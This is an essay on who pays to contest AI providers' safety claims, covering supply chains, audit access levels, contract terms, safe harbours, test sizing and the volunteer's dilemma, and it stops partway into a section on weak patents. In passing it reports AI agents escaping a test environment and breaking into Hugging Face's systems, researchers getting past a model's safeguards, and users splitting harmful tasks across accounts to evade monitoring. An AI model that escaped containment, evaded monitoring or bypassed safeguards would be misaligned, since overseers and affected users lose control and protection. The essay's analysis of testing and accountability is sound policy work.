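# Who pays to challenge an AI provider's safety claims when many users would benefit

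## What it means to contest a safety claim, and who would benefit

A safety claim is a statement by an AI company about how safe, accurate or well safeguarded its model is, or about the company's own safety practices. Contesting a claim means gathering evidence against it and using that evidence to get the claim corrected or withdrawn, or the company penalised. The challenger pays for this work, while much of the benefit goes to other people who use the same model.

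### Who relies on whom

AI products reach the public through a supply chain. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) searched more than 13,000 public documents and found about 9,700 organisations that pass models, data, chips, money and staff between them. An organisation is upstream of another if it supplies something the other's AI work depends on, and the recipient is downstream.

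A provider, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, develops a model and offers it to others. A downstream provider builds its own product on the model, for example a tool for screening job applicants. A deployer, such as a hospital or a bank, uses an AI system in its own work. Individuals use the model through a chat window. Deployers, downstream providers and individuals are all downstream users of the model, and one company can hold several of these roles at once.

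Downstream providers, deployers and individual users all take safety information on trust. A downstream provider needs to know how the model provider tested the model and where it fails in order to start its own risk assessment. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) explains that the European Union's AI Act requires the model provider to supply documentation for this purpose. The downstream provider then writes instructions for its own product, which the deployer has to follow. A mistake in the model provider's documents can therefore affect how a hospital ward uses the product. Individual users rely mostly on the model provider's public announcements.

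A company that builds on someone else's model cannot probe it as it would its own, which makes the provider's safety claims hard to check. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) examines how this affects the explanations such companies can give of their products' predictions. Leaving a provider is also hard because, as Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, an application built around one model's quirks is expensive to move to another. They add that large enterprise customers can have notable influence over a provider, which most downstream users cannot expect on their own.

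### Four kinds of claim

The easiest claim to recognise is a measured performance figure. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), which announced a new default model for ChatGPT, reported that in internal evaluations the model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims (false statements presented as fact) than the previous model on prompts about medicine, law and finance. An outsider can ask both models similar questions, but OpenAI can attribute any different result to the different questions unless it shares its prompts and grading rules.

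Some safety claims are about safeguards, the barriers that stop people misusing a model. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it reported that outside testers, working for rewards, had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. A jailbreak is a technique for getting round a model's safeguards, and a universal one unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Finding one universal jailbreak would end that record, and Anthropic conceded in the same announcement that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had already made progress towards one. But the claim allows for any number of narrower jailbreaks, so a challenger who finds one of those has found a real weakness without refuting the claim.

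A provider may also claim that it ran its safety tests and followed its own safety rules. OpenAI told a reporter in February 2026 that its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex had completed "our full testing and governance process". Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, challenged this. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk, and the group argued that this rating obliged the company to add safeguards against the model deceiving its makers or sabotaging their work. OpenAI answered that its framework was ambiguous, and that those safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. It believed this model could not, though it admitted that it had no definitive test for that ability. OpenAI's own safety report had described the high rating as "activating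 the associated safeguards", so the dispute is over which safeguards those were. The Midas Project could build much of its case by reading documents, but the records that would settle the matter are presumably inside OpenAI.

The judgement that overall risk is low is the hardest to pin down. In its published assessment of Claude Fable 5.1, a successor to Fable 5, Anthropic put the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting against its makers' intentions) at "low rather than very low". It attributed this to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. The two grades are close enough that the company had confused them before. On June 25, 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its Fable 5 safety report, which had given the risk as "low" where the body of the report had "very low". It is hard to think of a single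 experiment that could show which grade a model belongs in, so a challenger has to argue about how strongly the evidence supports the judgement. Such arguments can succeed, since Anthropic changed its own judgement when new incidents came to light.

### What a challenge costs

Contesting a safety claim has three stages: finding evidence, publishing it and forcing the provider to respond. Each stage requires different resources, so an organisation that can complete one may be unable to complete the next.

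Finding evidence takes access to the model, data (in practice, the number of questions the tester may put to it) and computing power. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) varied all three in simulated audits. More questions and computing power helped more than deeper access to the model's internals in estimating whether a model treated two groups of people differently. Access to the internals was decisive in detecting whether a company had doctored the answers it gave the auditor. A tester can buy questions and computing power, but only the provider of a closed model can grant access to its internals.

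Querying a model can be cheap. Goyal and colleagues' largest lie-detection trials used 3,000 queries per model. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent and $50 per million received, 3,000 queries of 1,000 tokens each way would cost $180. Skilled people cost far more. After OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three researchers conducted the only outside investigation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance, and Goyal and colleagues note that they could not query the main model involved.

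Publishing a challenge costs little money, but it puts the relationship with the supplier at risk and sometimes requires a lawyer. Researchers who probe models risk losing their access or receiving legal threats, according to the literature reviewed in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) found no major provider that offered outside testers comprehensive protection, and found that providers' policies often discouraged them. A deployer has a stronger reason to keep quiet than a university group does, because losing its account could mean losing a system its staff use every day rather than a research project.

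Invited testers avoid that risk, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that providers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that draws on non-public information. In the Hugging Face inquiry, OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public. Invited testers therefore need permission to publish the details that would make their case, and outsiders who are free to publish often don't have those details.

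Forcing a provider to respond mostly takes time and someone with power over the company. The Midas Project made its accusation against OpenAI under a new California law, SB 53, which requires large AI companies to follow their published safety frameworks and forbids misleading statements about compliance. Penalties could run into millions of dollars. OpenAI denied any violation, and the state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In July, Fortune (2026) was still reporting that experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly put the same safeguard in place.

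Within days of Fable 5's launch, researchers at Amazon found a way past some of its safeguards. The US government learned of their report and on June 12 barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* called the finding narrow and objected to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Anthropic later reported that much weaker models could reproduce the results, but it still built a new filter, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted its order on June 30.

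By Anthropic's account, a minor finding led it to change the product within three weeks, while a detailed complaint about OpenAI's process had led to no public enforcement after five months. The cases differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but the government's order seems to have mattered more than the strength of the evidence. Anthropic changed the safeguard but still maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Amazon was also an unusual challenger. Fortune (2026) describes it as one of Anthropic's top investors, and by the end of June the two companies were drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. A small clinic that embarrassed its supplier could not count on being treated as well.

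### Why each user has reason to wait

Economists call something a public good when one person's use of it leaves no less for others and it is hard to exclude people who have not paid. Street lighting is the usual example. People who benefit from work that others paid for are free-riding. This is more a practical problem than a moral one, because a street stays dark if everyone on it waits for a neighbour to buy the lamp.

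A published finding about a shared model comes close to this. Suppose one hospital showed that OpenAI's 52.5% improvement disappeared on questions about drug doses. Every other hospital could read the result and act on it without leaving the first any less informed. So could pharmacies, software firms that sell to hospitals, and patients asking ChatGPT at home. OpenAI says hundreds of millions of people use the model daily. Brundage and colleagues make a similar case for auditing providers, arguing that safety improvements to a model carry over into the many products built on it and that a shared assessment spares each business or agency from attempting its own.

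Buyers' ignorance makes the problem worse. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) treats test scores as stand-ins for qualities that customers cannot judge directly, sometimes even after using the product. Unlike a café's customers, who notice bad coffee, a deployer may never notice that its model is wrong somewhat more often than advertised, so it may not know there is anything worth contesting.

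The first hospital would pay the full cost and bear all the risk of annoying its supplier, but would get only a small share of the benefit. Every other hospital faces the same trade-off, so they can all sensibly decline, even when the finding's total value to them would be many times its cost. A hospital with a large enough stake may still go ahead.

Contesting a safety claim is an imperfect example of a public good, partly because the findings go out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) announced replacements for GPT‑5.5 Instant on August 6, three months after the hallucination figure appeared. A hospital that spent the summer testing that figure would have published results on a model that ChatGPT was retiring. Not everyone gains from a successful challenge, either. After Amazon's report, Fable 5's users went without the model for more than two weeks, and Anthropic concedes in *Redeploying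 Fable 5* (2026) that the new filter flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. A programmer with no interest in cyberattacks might reasonably wish that Amazon had never made its report.

Some findings are hardly public goods because they depend on one deployer's own setting. OpenAI measured hallucinations in an earlier model, GPT-5.2, on prompts typical of ChatGPT conversations. A law firm that feeds a model its own contracts is using it differently, and other firms can learn from a test on those contracts only to the extent that their own are similar. Free-riding is less of a concern here because the firm cannot get its answer from anyone else's test, so it has a reason to pay for its own.

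Other findings would help many people, but their owner can keep them private. Before Fable 5 launched, customers with early access ran their own tests, including the trading firm IMC, which used its own trading-analysis evaluations. A company that keeps such results to itself can choose models better than its rivals do. It can also report a flaw privately to the provider and ask for a repair. If the provider fixes the model, all users benefit, even though they don't know about the flaw. But if it only gives that customer a workaround, the public claim goes uncorrected and nobody else learns that it was wrong. The public heard about IMC's tests through a favourable summary in Anthropic's launch announcement.

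Someone has to pay for a finding even when it is public and useful to many people. An article in Tech Policy Press about independent assessments of general-purpose AI models reports that no suitable funding mechanism exists yet, and that the philanthropy now filling the gap is unpredictable and too small. Funding alone is not enough, because whoever controls the result can bury it, and a provider that answers to nobody can ignore it. With Fable 5, Amazon's staff did the testing, the government acted on what they found, and Anthropic answered to the government. The model's other users had no part in this. Any arrangement for contesting claims on their behalf has to settle who pays, who controls the result, and who the provider must answer to.

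## Turning the claim into a test, getting permission and pricing the work

To test an accuracy figure it doubts in a provider's announcement, a hospital has to write down exactly what the provider claimed, decide which result would refute it, find out what access the test needs, check whether its contract allows the test, and price the work. For example, a hypothetical provider might claim that its model gets fewer than 1% of drug-dosing questions wrong when the true figure is 2%.

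### Writing the claim down

"Fewer than 1% wrong" leaves out most of what a tester needs, including which model it describes. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI products. Developers told them that a name like Claude covers several model families, versions and modes, which people reach through a website, an API (a direct connection for software) or another company's product. Developers need those details to fix a flaw, yet most of the reporting forms collected only the model's name or left the rest to free text. If a challenger omits the version, the provider can easily reply that the hospital tested something else.

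A usable statement of the dosing claim might read:

> Version 3.2 of the model, used through the API with web search off, gives a wrong answer to fewer than 1% of the dosing questions that hospital pharmacists ask it between March 1 and March 14. An answer is wrong if following it would put the dose outside the hospital's own guidelines.

The provider could dispute any of those details, and it is cheaper to have that argument before paying anyone to grade answers. The hospital can ask the provider to fill in what the announcement left out. If the provider doesn't reply, the hospital can publish its own reading of the claim next to the result.

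Many safety claims are hard to turn into tests. Outside assessors mostly measure what models can do and seldom confirm particular claims. Brundage and colleagues attribute this partly to claims about how well safeguards work often being vague, and to companies' safety frameworks often setting a very high level for what counts as an unacceptable risk. A model could do a lot of damage while the company still kept its promise to stay below that level.

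Other claims are precise, but no result from a customer's own test could disprove them. OpenAI's figure of 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims described its internal evaluations, so it would still be true if a hospital found no improvement. Phrases like "up to" and "designed to" have much the same effect. The hospital can still contest the impression that the improvement carries over to its own questions. It should say from the start that it is contesting this impression, or the provider can defend the literal claim without addressing it.

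### Choosing the result that would refute it

Suppose the hospital asks 100 questions and finds two wrong answers. The observed error rate is 2%, but a model with a true rate of 1% would make two or more mistakes in 100 about a quarter of the time. The hospital needs a larger sample, and its size depends on how much of each of two risks the hospital chooses to accept.

One is the risk of accusing a provider whose claim is true. Statisticians call this the significance level, and 5% is a common choice. The other is the risk of missing a false claim. If the hospital accepts a 10% risk of a miss, its test has 90% power. The test is one-sided, because the hospital only wants to know whether the error rate is above 1%. The number of graded answers it needs, n, is then approximately:

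**n = [ (z₁ × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂ × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀) ]²**

Here p₀ is the claimed error rate, 0.01, and p₁ is the true one, 0.02. The values z₁ = 1.645 and z₂ = 1.282 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% and 10% risks. Putting in the numbers gives:

**n = [ (1.645 × 0.0995 + 1.282 × 0.14) ÷ 0.01 ]² ≈ 1,180**

In 1,180 answers, a model with a 1% error rate would make about 12 mistakes on average, and one with a 2% rate about 24. The hospital rejects the claim if it counts 18 or more mistakes. The formula is an approximation, and the exact risk of a false accusation at that cut-off is about 5.5%. A hospital that expects a hostile reply could grade 1,240 answers and set the cut-off at 19, which brings the risk below 5% and keeps the power at 90%.

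If the count were below 18, the hospital could report only that it had failed to refute the claim, not that the claim was true. With a real error rate of 1.5%, for example, the claim would be false, but this test would fail to detect that about half the time.

It also has to fix the sample size, the cut-off and the definition of an error before it sees any answers. Otherwise it could stop counting when the results suit it, or decide later that borderline answers were wrong. Brundage and colleagues recommend this practice, called pre-registration, for AI audits. They also want test environments in which the company cannot watch or influence the tests, which suggests lodging the plan with a third party rather than the provider. They would let the company correct factual errors in a draft and put its objections on record.

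### What each level of access can show

The dosing test needs only an ordinary customer account. For claims that require more access to test, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade audits by how much a sceptic could rely on their conclusions.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors could catch | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
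| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several model versions through an API, with safety filters on or off; some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; a partial view of the model's workings, internal records, staff interviews | Sloppy safety practice; cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the sampled areas; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
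| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

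Brundage and colleagues say these prices are very uncertain, and they list several possible sources of money without recommending one. In January 2026 they thought AAL-1 was achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 would be very difficult and AAL-4 was not yet feasible.

A challenger can use the levels to see which claims it cannot test. The Midas Project disputed whether OpenAI had followed its own safety rules. An AAL-2 audit could confirm that a company followed its release rules for a particular model, after months with internal records that the Midas Project did not have. A claim that a company's overall risk is low also covers models it never releases, so testing it probably requires AAL-3.

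A hospital with a customer account has less access than even an AAL-1 auditor, but limited access handicaps a challenger less than it would an auditor. A challenger needs only one solid counterexample, whereas an auditor who wants to confirm a claim has to rule out whatever the company might be hiding. Brundage and colleagues point out that the worst failure a tester finds is only a lower bound on how badly a system can behave. This is a serious weakness in a test meant to reassure people, but it doesn't weaken a refutation.

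Special access can spoil a test. Some people evade a provider's monitoring by splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces and spreading them over several accounts. To find out whether the provider would detect this, a tester has to look like any other customer and may have to break the provider's terms of use.

### What the contract allows

Customers have a fairly strong contractual basis for testing accuracy. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which govern business customers, give the customer the "responsibility to evaluate whether Outputs are appropriate" for its use. OpenAI's business agreement of May 2025 made customers solely responsible for "evaluating the accuracy and appropriateness of Output". A provider would struggle to object to a test that its own contract leaves to the customer. OpenAI has since replaced that agreement with a version that ConductAtlas (2026),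 a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, dates to January 1, 2026, so a customer should check each clause against the current text.

Both documents also restrict what the provider may do with the test questions. Anthropic may not train models on what its business customers send or receive, and OpenAI agreed not to use such material to improve its services without the customer's consent. This matters because the hospital may want to repeat the test, and a model trained on the questions could do well on them without getting better at dosing.

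A customer who tries to jailbreak the model without permission breaks OpenAI's 2025 agreement, which says customers may not "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations for the Services". The agreement normally protects each side from claims for indirect losses, such as lost profits, but a customer who breaks this rule loses that protection. Anthropic's main terms have no matching clause. They prohibit building competing products and reverse engineering the service, and asking the model ordinary questions and grading the answers does not look much like either. But the terms also bind customers to a separate usage policy and to terms for particular services, which a tester needs to read as well.

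Anthropic's main terms contain no clause against publishing test results, and the customer owns the model's answers. Customers also owned the answers under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, but neither side could make "any public statement about its relationship with the other Party" without written permission. A hospital could probably publish that a named model got 24 of 1,180 dosing questions wrong. Its legal position would be weaker if it added that it had bought the system from OpenAI, and a lawyer should check the wording before publication. Customers could also ask once a year for the results of OpenAI's independent security audits, but only as confidential information, so they could not quote them in public.

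Losing the account is the larger worry. Anthropic may suspend a customer if it "reasonably believes or determines" that the customer is breaking its rules, and it accepts no liability for the customer's resulting losses. It can also end the agreement on 30 days' notice without giving a reason. OpenAI's 2025 agreement was safer for customers. OpenAI could suspend a customer for breaking the agreement or its policies, but either side could end the contract early only if the other became insolvent, ceased business or failed to fix a serious breach. Individual users have less protection. OpenAI's consumer terms, which ConductAtlas last checked in July 2026, let the company close an account if it determines that the person's use "could cause risk or harm to OpenAI, our users, or anyone else", a standard broad enough to cover much honest testing.

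Even if the test succeeds, the hospital may have no remedy under the contract. Anthropic expressly declines to guarantee that its model's answers are accurate. OpenAI's 2025 agreement warranted that the service would match its documentation in all material respects, so a customer's remedy under it may depend on whether the disputed claim appears in the documentation or only in a launch announcement.

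### Safe harbours for good-faith testers

Anyone who wants to probe safeguards therefore needs the provider's permission, or protection from the consequences of testing without it. In July 2023 leading AI companies promised at the White House to encourage outsiders to find and report weaknesses. Almost a year later few had kept that promise, according to the Federation of American Scientists, a US policy organisation. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, a commitment to protect people who test AI systems in good faith.

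*A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*, a post in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, proposes two voluntary commitments for AI companies. A legal safe harbour would protect public-interest researchers from legal action if they followed established practices for disclosing security flaws. A technical safe harbour would stop the company from closing their accounts. Researchers need both, because a promise not to sue does little for someone who loses access halfway through a test. Both commitments would cover research into any kind of flaw, including attempts to make a model produce material that the company's terms forbid.

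Existing law only partly protects people who test AI systems. At an October 2024 workshop, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council argued that the law already provides for security testing but needs to explicitly cover tests for bias, toxicity and other harmful output. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) summarises the discussion.

Under a broad safe harbour, someone could extract dangerous instructions from a model and call it research. Brundage and colleagues favour a narrower one. Testers would have to work under disclosed rules, report flaws responsibly, avoid misusing sensitive information and be able to demonstrate all this if a dispute arose. They also want to avoid a gap in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm. A provider could offer most of this without any new law, by publishing its permission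 to test and promising not to retaliate. A hospital would still be vulnerable, because it might lose the service months before it could show that it had acted in good faith.

HackerOne, which runs programmes for outsiders to report security flaws to companies, launched a standard safe harbour for AI research on January 20, 2026. SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026) reports that it gives testers clear authorisation and legal protection. Under HackerOne's wording, the main purpose of the work must be to make the AI system or its users safer. Testers may not be acting in good faith if they demand payment before handing over findings or copy the system to build a competitor.

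The safe harbour covers only the systems of the company that adopts it. A software firm that sells a dosing assistant built on someone else's model can authorise tests of the assistant but not of the underlying model. Since the disputed safety claim is usually about that model, the model provider has to adopt the safe harbour too.

It would be rash to assume that any leading provider offers full protection. Stanford HAI's February 2025 brief found that none of the seven developers it covered did, though it predates HackerOne's standard. Anthropic takes vulnerability reports through HackerOne, OpenAI through a similar company called Bugcrowd, and Google through its own programme, each with its own rules about what it accepts. These channels do not in themselves give permission to test. A tester should look for a written commitment from the provider that covers safety as well as security and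 protects both the tester and their account.

The dosing test hardly needs a safe harbour, since it consists of ordinary questions from a paying customer. The hospital's lawyers would spend most of their time working out what the hospital can publish.

### Wrong versions, unfair questions and expired findings

A hospital with a sound plan and a permissive contract can still end up testing a different system from the one the claim covers. Brundage and colleagues report that providers sometimes substitute a compressed or weaker model when their systems are overloaded, without telling anyone. Some have updated a model during an evaluation, which invalidated the earlier results. Even when the model stays the same, its behaviour can change with the hidden instructions the provider gives it, the filters on its answers, or the tools it can use. The hospital can reduce the problem by running all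 its questions within a few days, recording the version and settings each time, and repeating a few of the first questions at the end to see whether the answers have changed. It should also test through the channel the claim describes, because results from the API may not apply to the chat window, or vice versa.

An unrepresentative set of questions can make a true claim look false. Suppose the model gets 10% of questions about children's doses wrong but only 0.5% of the others. If children's doses make up 5% of the questions pharmacists ask, the overall error rate is 0.975% and the provider's claim is true. A tester who is especially worried about children's doses and makes them 20% of the test would expect an error rate of 2.4%. The hospital would then wrongly accuse the provider of making a false claim. It can avoid this by drawing questions at random from those its pharmacists have actually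 asked, after removing patients' details. The 10% error rate on children's doses might well be the more important finding, but the hospital should report it separately because the provider's claim is about the overall rate.

Graders make mistakes too, and their mistakes distort the result more when the model's errors are rare. If graders wrongly mark down 1% of correct answers, a model with a true error rate of 1% will appear to have a rate of almost 2%. A second specialist should therefore check every answer the first one marked wrong, which is cheap because there should be only about two dozen. Checking a random sample of the answers marked right would show whether the first grader was too lenient.

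Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions, even if they were correct at the time, can become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes. They would attach conditions to each finding, such as the model version and safety settings, and automatically withdraw or downgrade the finding when one of these changed significantly. Nobody has yet agreed how big a change should trigger a new review. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing how a company is run every year or half-year, reviewing each major release afresh, and running continuous automated checks on how the model behaves through its API. A hospital that tests once should put the version and test dates next to the headline figure, because the result describes the system only as it was then.

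### Pricing the work

At Claude Fable 5's launch price, running 1,180 questions with 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output each would cost about $71, so nearly all the money would go to paying people. If a specialist charging $200 an hour takes half an hour to grade each answer, grading costs $100 an answer, or $118,000. Suppose test design, second checks and legal advice cost another $82,000. The hospital would then pay about $200,000 to test one claim about one version of one model.

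These prices are assumptions, and the total also depends on how false the claim is. The closer the true error rate is to the claimed one, the more answers it takes to tell them apart. With the same claim, the same risks and the same prices, the cost changes as follows:

| True error rate | Graded answers needed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | about 370 | about $119,000 |
| 2% | about 1,180 | about $200,000 |
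| 1.5% | about 4,080 | about $490,000 |

A provider that exaggerates slightly is therefore much harder to catch than one that exaggerates a lot. The hospital has to choose its sample size before it knows the true rate, so in practice it would start from the lowest rate that would change its decisions. If it would keep using the model at 1.5% but not at 2%, it has no reason to pay for the larger test needed to detect a rate of 1.5%.

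The test costs $200,000, less than the $300,000 to $600,000 that Brundage and colleagues estimate for the most basic audit, but it covers far less. When a new version came out, the hospital could reuse its questions and much of the legal work, but it would have to pay for the grading again, about $118,000 each time. If the invented model lasted three months, as GPT‑5.5 Instant did, and the hospital finished its test on the day of release, it would have paid about $67,000 for each month its finding stayed current.

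## Working out whether one deployer will pay alone

Suppose 40 hospitals use the model from the dosing example, and each would gain $30,000 from learning its true error rate. Together they would gain $1.2 million from a test that costs $200,000. But a hospital that paid for the whole test would end up $170,000 worse off, so none of them has a financial reason to pay for it alone.

The $30,000 is an expected gain. A deployer can estimate its own by multiplying the chance that the test would refute the claim by the amount it would then save, for example by switching models or having pharmacists check more of the answers. A hospital that puts the chance at one in five and the saving at $150,000 gets $30,000. The saving lasts only until the provider replaces the model.

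If seven of the hospitals split the bill, each would pay about $28,600 and come out slightly ahead, but with only six, each would pay $33,300 and lose money. A hospital that expects seven others to pay does best by staying out, because it gets the result for free. One that expects only three others to pay also does best by staying out, because its share would be $50,000. A hospital gains by paying only if exactly six others are willing to pay, and it has little reason to expect that exact number from the 39 others. One way around this is a pledge that binds nobody until enough hospitals have signed.

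### Small groups and large ones

The economist Mancur Olson built a general theory on this kind of arithmetic in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If the total gain stays at $1.2 million, three hospitals would gain $400,000 each, and any of them would buy the test alone. Seven would gain about $171,000 each, so none would pay alone, but two could share the cost, and each would notice immediately if the other backed out. With 40 hospitals, seven would have to share the cost, and every hospital could hope that seven others would come forward. Somebody would also have to find and persuade those seven, and nobody wants to pay for that work either.

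Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, quote Olson's conclusion that the larger a group is, "the less likely that it will act to obtain even a minimal amount" of what its members want. He reasons partly that each member of a larger group gets a smaller share of the same gain, which is true of a fixed sum of money but not of a published finding. A large group might therefore still get the test paid for if each member gained enough to pay for it alone.

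### When one payer would be enough

If each hospital instead gained $500,000, one that bought the test would come out $300,000 ahead even if nobody else contributed. Each hospital would still prefer that another one pay, so that it could keep the full $500,000. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described this situation in 1985 and named it the volunteer's dilemma. In the basic version, everyone decides at the same time, without talking to the others.

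Guha (2020) also sets out this derivation in *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma*. Let n be the number of deployers, b what each gains from the test, c the cost of the test, and q the probability that any one deployer abstains. A deployer that pays gets b − c whatever the others do, while one that abstains gets b unless all n − 1 others abstain too, which happens with probability q^(n−1).

If everyone were certain to pay, each would do better by abstaining. If everyone were certain to abstain, each would do better by paying. So when all the deployers behave alike, the situation is stable only if paying and abstaining are worth the same:

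**b − c = b × (1 − q^(n−1))**

Solving for q gives the probability that one deployer abstains:

**q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1))**

Nobody runs the test if all n deployers abstain, which has the probability:

**qⁿ = (c/b)^(n/(n−1))**

Here c/b is $200,000 ÷ $500,000, or 0.4.

| Number of deployers | Chance that a given deployer pays | Chance that nobody pays |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 16% |
| 10 | 10% | 36% |
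| 40 | 2% | 39% |

With 40 hospitals there are more potential payers, but each is so much less willing to pay that it is more likely nobody buys the test. There is a 39% chance that nobody spends the $200,000 and the hospitals miss out on $20 million of combined benefit. On average each hospital gets $300,000, the same as if it had bought the test itself, because the losses when everyone waits cancel out the gains from free-riding. Hospitals can also waste money by duplicating the test, and with two hospitals there is a 36% chance that both pay for it.

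The chance that nobody pays can never exceed c/b, so adding deployers beyond about ten hardly changes it. The cost of the test matters much more. If the test cost $50,000 instead of $200,000, the chance that none of the 40 hospitals paid would fall from 39% to 9%.

The formula applies to deployers who cannot settle in advance who will pay. An arrangement in which one known hospital buys the test while the other 39 wait would be just as stable, and the test would be certain to happen. Hospitals that can talk to each other might manage this, although each would still prefer that another hospital pay.

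### How people behave in experiments

Large groups have done much better in the laboratory than the formula predicts. In *Yes, I'll do it*, Kopányi-Peuker (2018) put 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia into groups of 3, 15, 39 or about 100. Everyone in a group received €10 if at least one member volunteered, and each volunteer paid either €5 or €8. People knew the size of their group and decided only once.

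At the €5 cost, 31% of people in groups of three volunteered, almost exactly as predicted. In the larger groups, 20% to 23% volunteered, although the formula predicts about 2% for a group of 39. A third of the three-person groups had no volunteer, but all 16 larger groups had at least one, including the eight that faced the €8 cost, for which the formula predicted only about a one-in-five chance of that happening. However, 12 of the 16 were groups of 15, and Kopányi-Peuker ran only one group of 39 and one of about 100 at each cost, so there is little evidence on very large groups.

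Earlier experiments had similar results. Kopányi-Peuker reports that Goeree and colleagues had groups of up to 12 people play the game 20 times. Individuals volunteered less often in bigger groups, as the theory predicts, but bigger groups were more likely to have at least one volunteer. According to Guha, Franzen found in 1995 that every group of more than nine people succeeded.

In the largest test, Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025, *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*) paid people on a German crowdworking site €0.90 to rate 30 online comments for hate speech. They then asked each worker to rate another 30. If at least one person in the team agreed, everyone in it received another €0.90. Nobody knew whether a teammate had already volunteered. Between 51% and 55% of workers volunteered in teams of 3, 30 and 300, with no significant difference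 between team sizes. A repeat with 2,733 people gave almost the same result.

The workers responded to incentives. When Hillenbrand and colleagues paid people only for their own extra work, 68.4% agreed to do it, compared with 27.1% when they offered no extra pay. The rate among team members was in between, so some of them were free-riding, but free-riding was about as common in a team of three as in a team of 300. This wasn't because they had overlooked their team's size, since 93% could recall it afterwards.

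People who expected a teammate to volunteer were more likely to volunteer themselves, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Workers may not have wanted to look selfish, to themselves or to their employer. They also knew that the ratings would go into research on hate speech. In another experiment with 338 people, Hillenbrand and colleagues told some of them that nobody would use the extra work. In that group, volunteering fell from 71.9% in teams of three to 55.1% in teams of 30. Among people who believed the work mattered, the drop was smaller and not statistically significant. Hospital staff who worry about wrong doses might therefore behave more generously than a retailer checking its shopping assistant. Even workers who were told the extra work wouldn't be used volunteered often enough that a team of 30 would almost certainly have had at least one volunteer.

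One explanation, from Guha, is that some people always volunteer because they plan for the worst case, in which nobody else acts. A big enough group is likely to contain such a person, even if everyone else free-rides. Bergstrom and colleagues found a slightly different kind of volunteer, who wants to be the one who helps. In their experiment, all but one member of each group received $10, and any of those who received it could give up $1 or $4 so that the remaining member got something. Volunteers could wait to see whether someone else would pay, but many chose to give at the first opportunity. When helping was anonymous, 22% chose this at a cost of $1 and 15% at $4. Publicly naming the donor raised those shares to 36% and 19%.

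If each of 40 hospitals had an independent 5% chance of being eager enough to pay whether or not the others did, there would be an 87% chance that at least one was. A university hospital might be that eager if it wanted the credit for a publication.

However, the workers' 53% should not be applied to hospitals. It would mean that about 21 of the 40 bought the same test, at a combined cost of more than $4 million. The people in these experiments risked a few euros or a few minutes, and nobody could punish them for volunteering. A hospital manager has to get $200,000 approved and may annoy an important supplier. The experiments give good reason to doubt that large groups must fail when one member can profitably pay. They give much less reason for optimism about the original case, where a hospital would spend $200,000 to gain $30,000. The nearest comparison is the 27.1% who did extra ratings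 for nothing, which took them about a quarter of an hour.

Another problem is delay, which these one-off decisions leave out. Kopányi-Peuker describes an experiment by Babcock and colleagues in which groups of three had two minutes to find a volunteer. About 84% of the groups found one, but roughly two-thirds of those did so only in the last moments. The groups lost nothing by waiting as long as somebody eventually acted. But if a hospital waits two months to see whether another will test a model, the provider may by then be about to replace that model.

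### The parallel with weak patents

Companies that want to get rid of a weak patent face a similar problem. Patent offices sometimes grant patents for things that were not new. A company using the patented idea can try to have the patent struck down, and if it wins, every other user benefits too.

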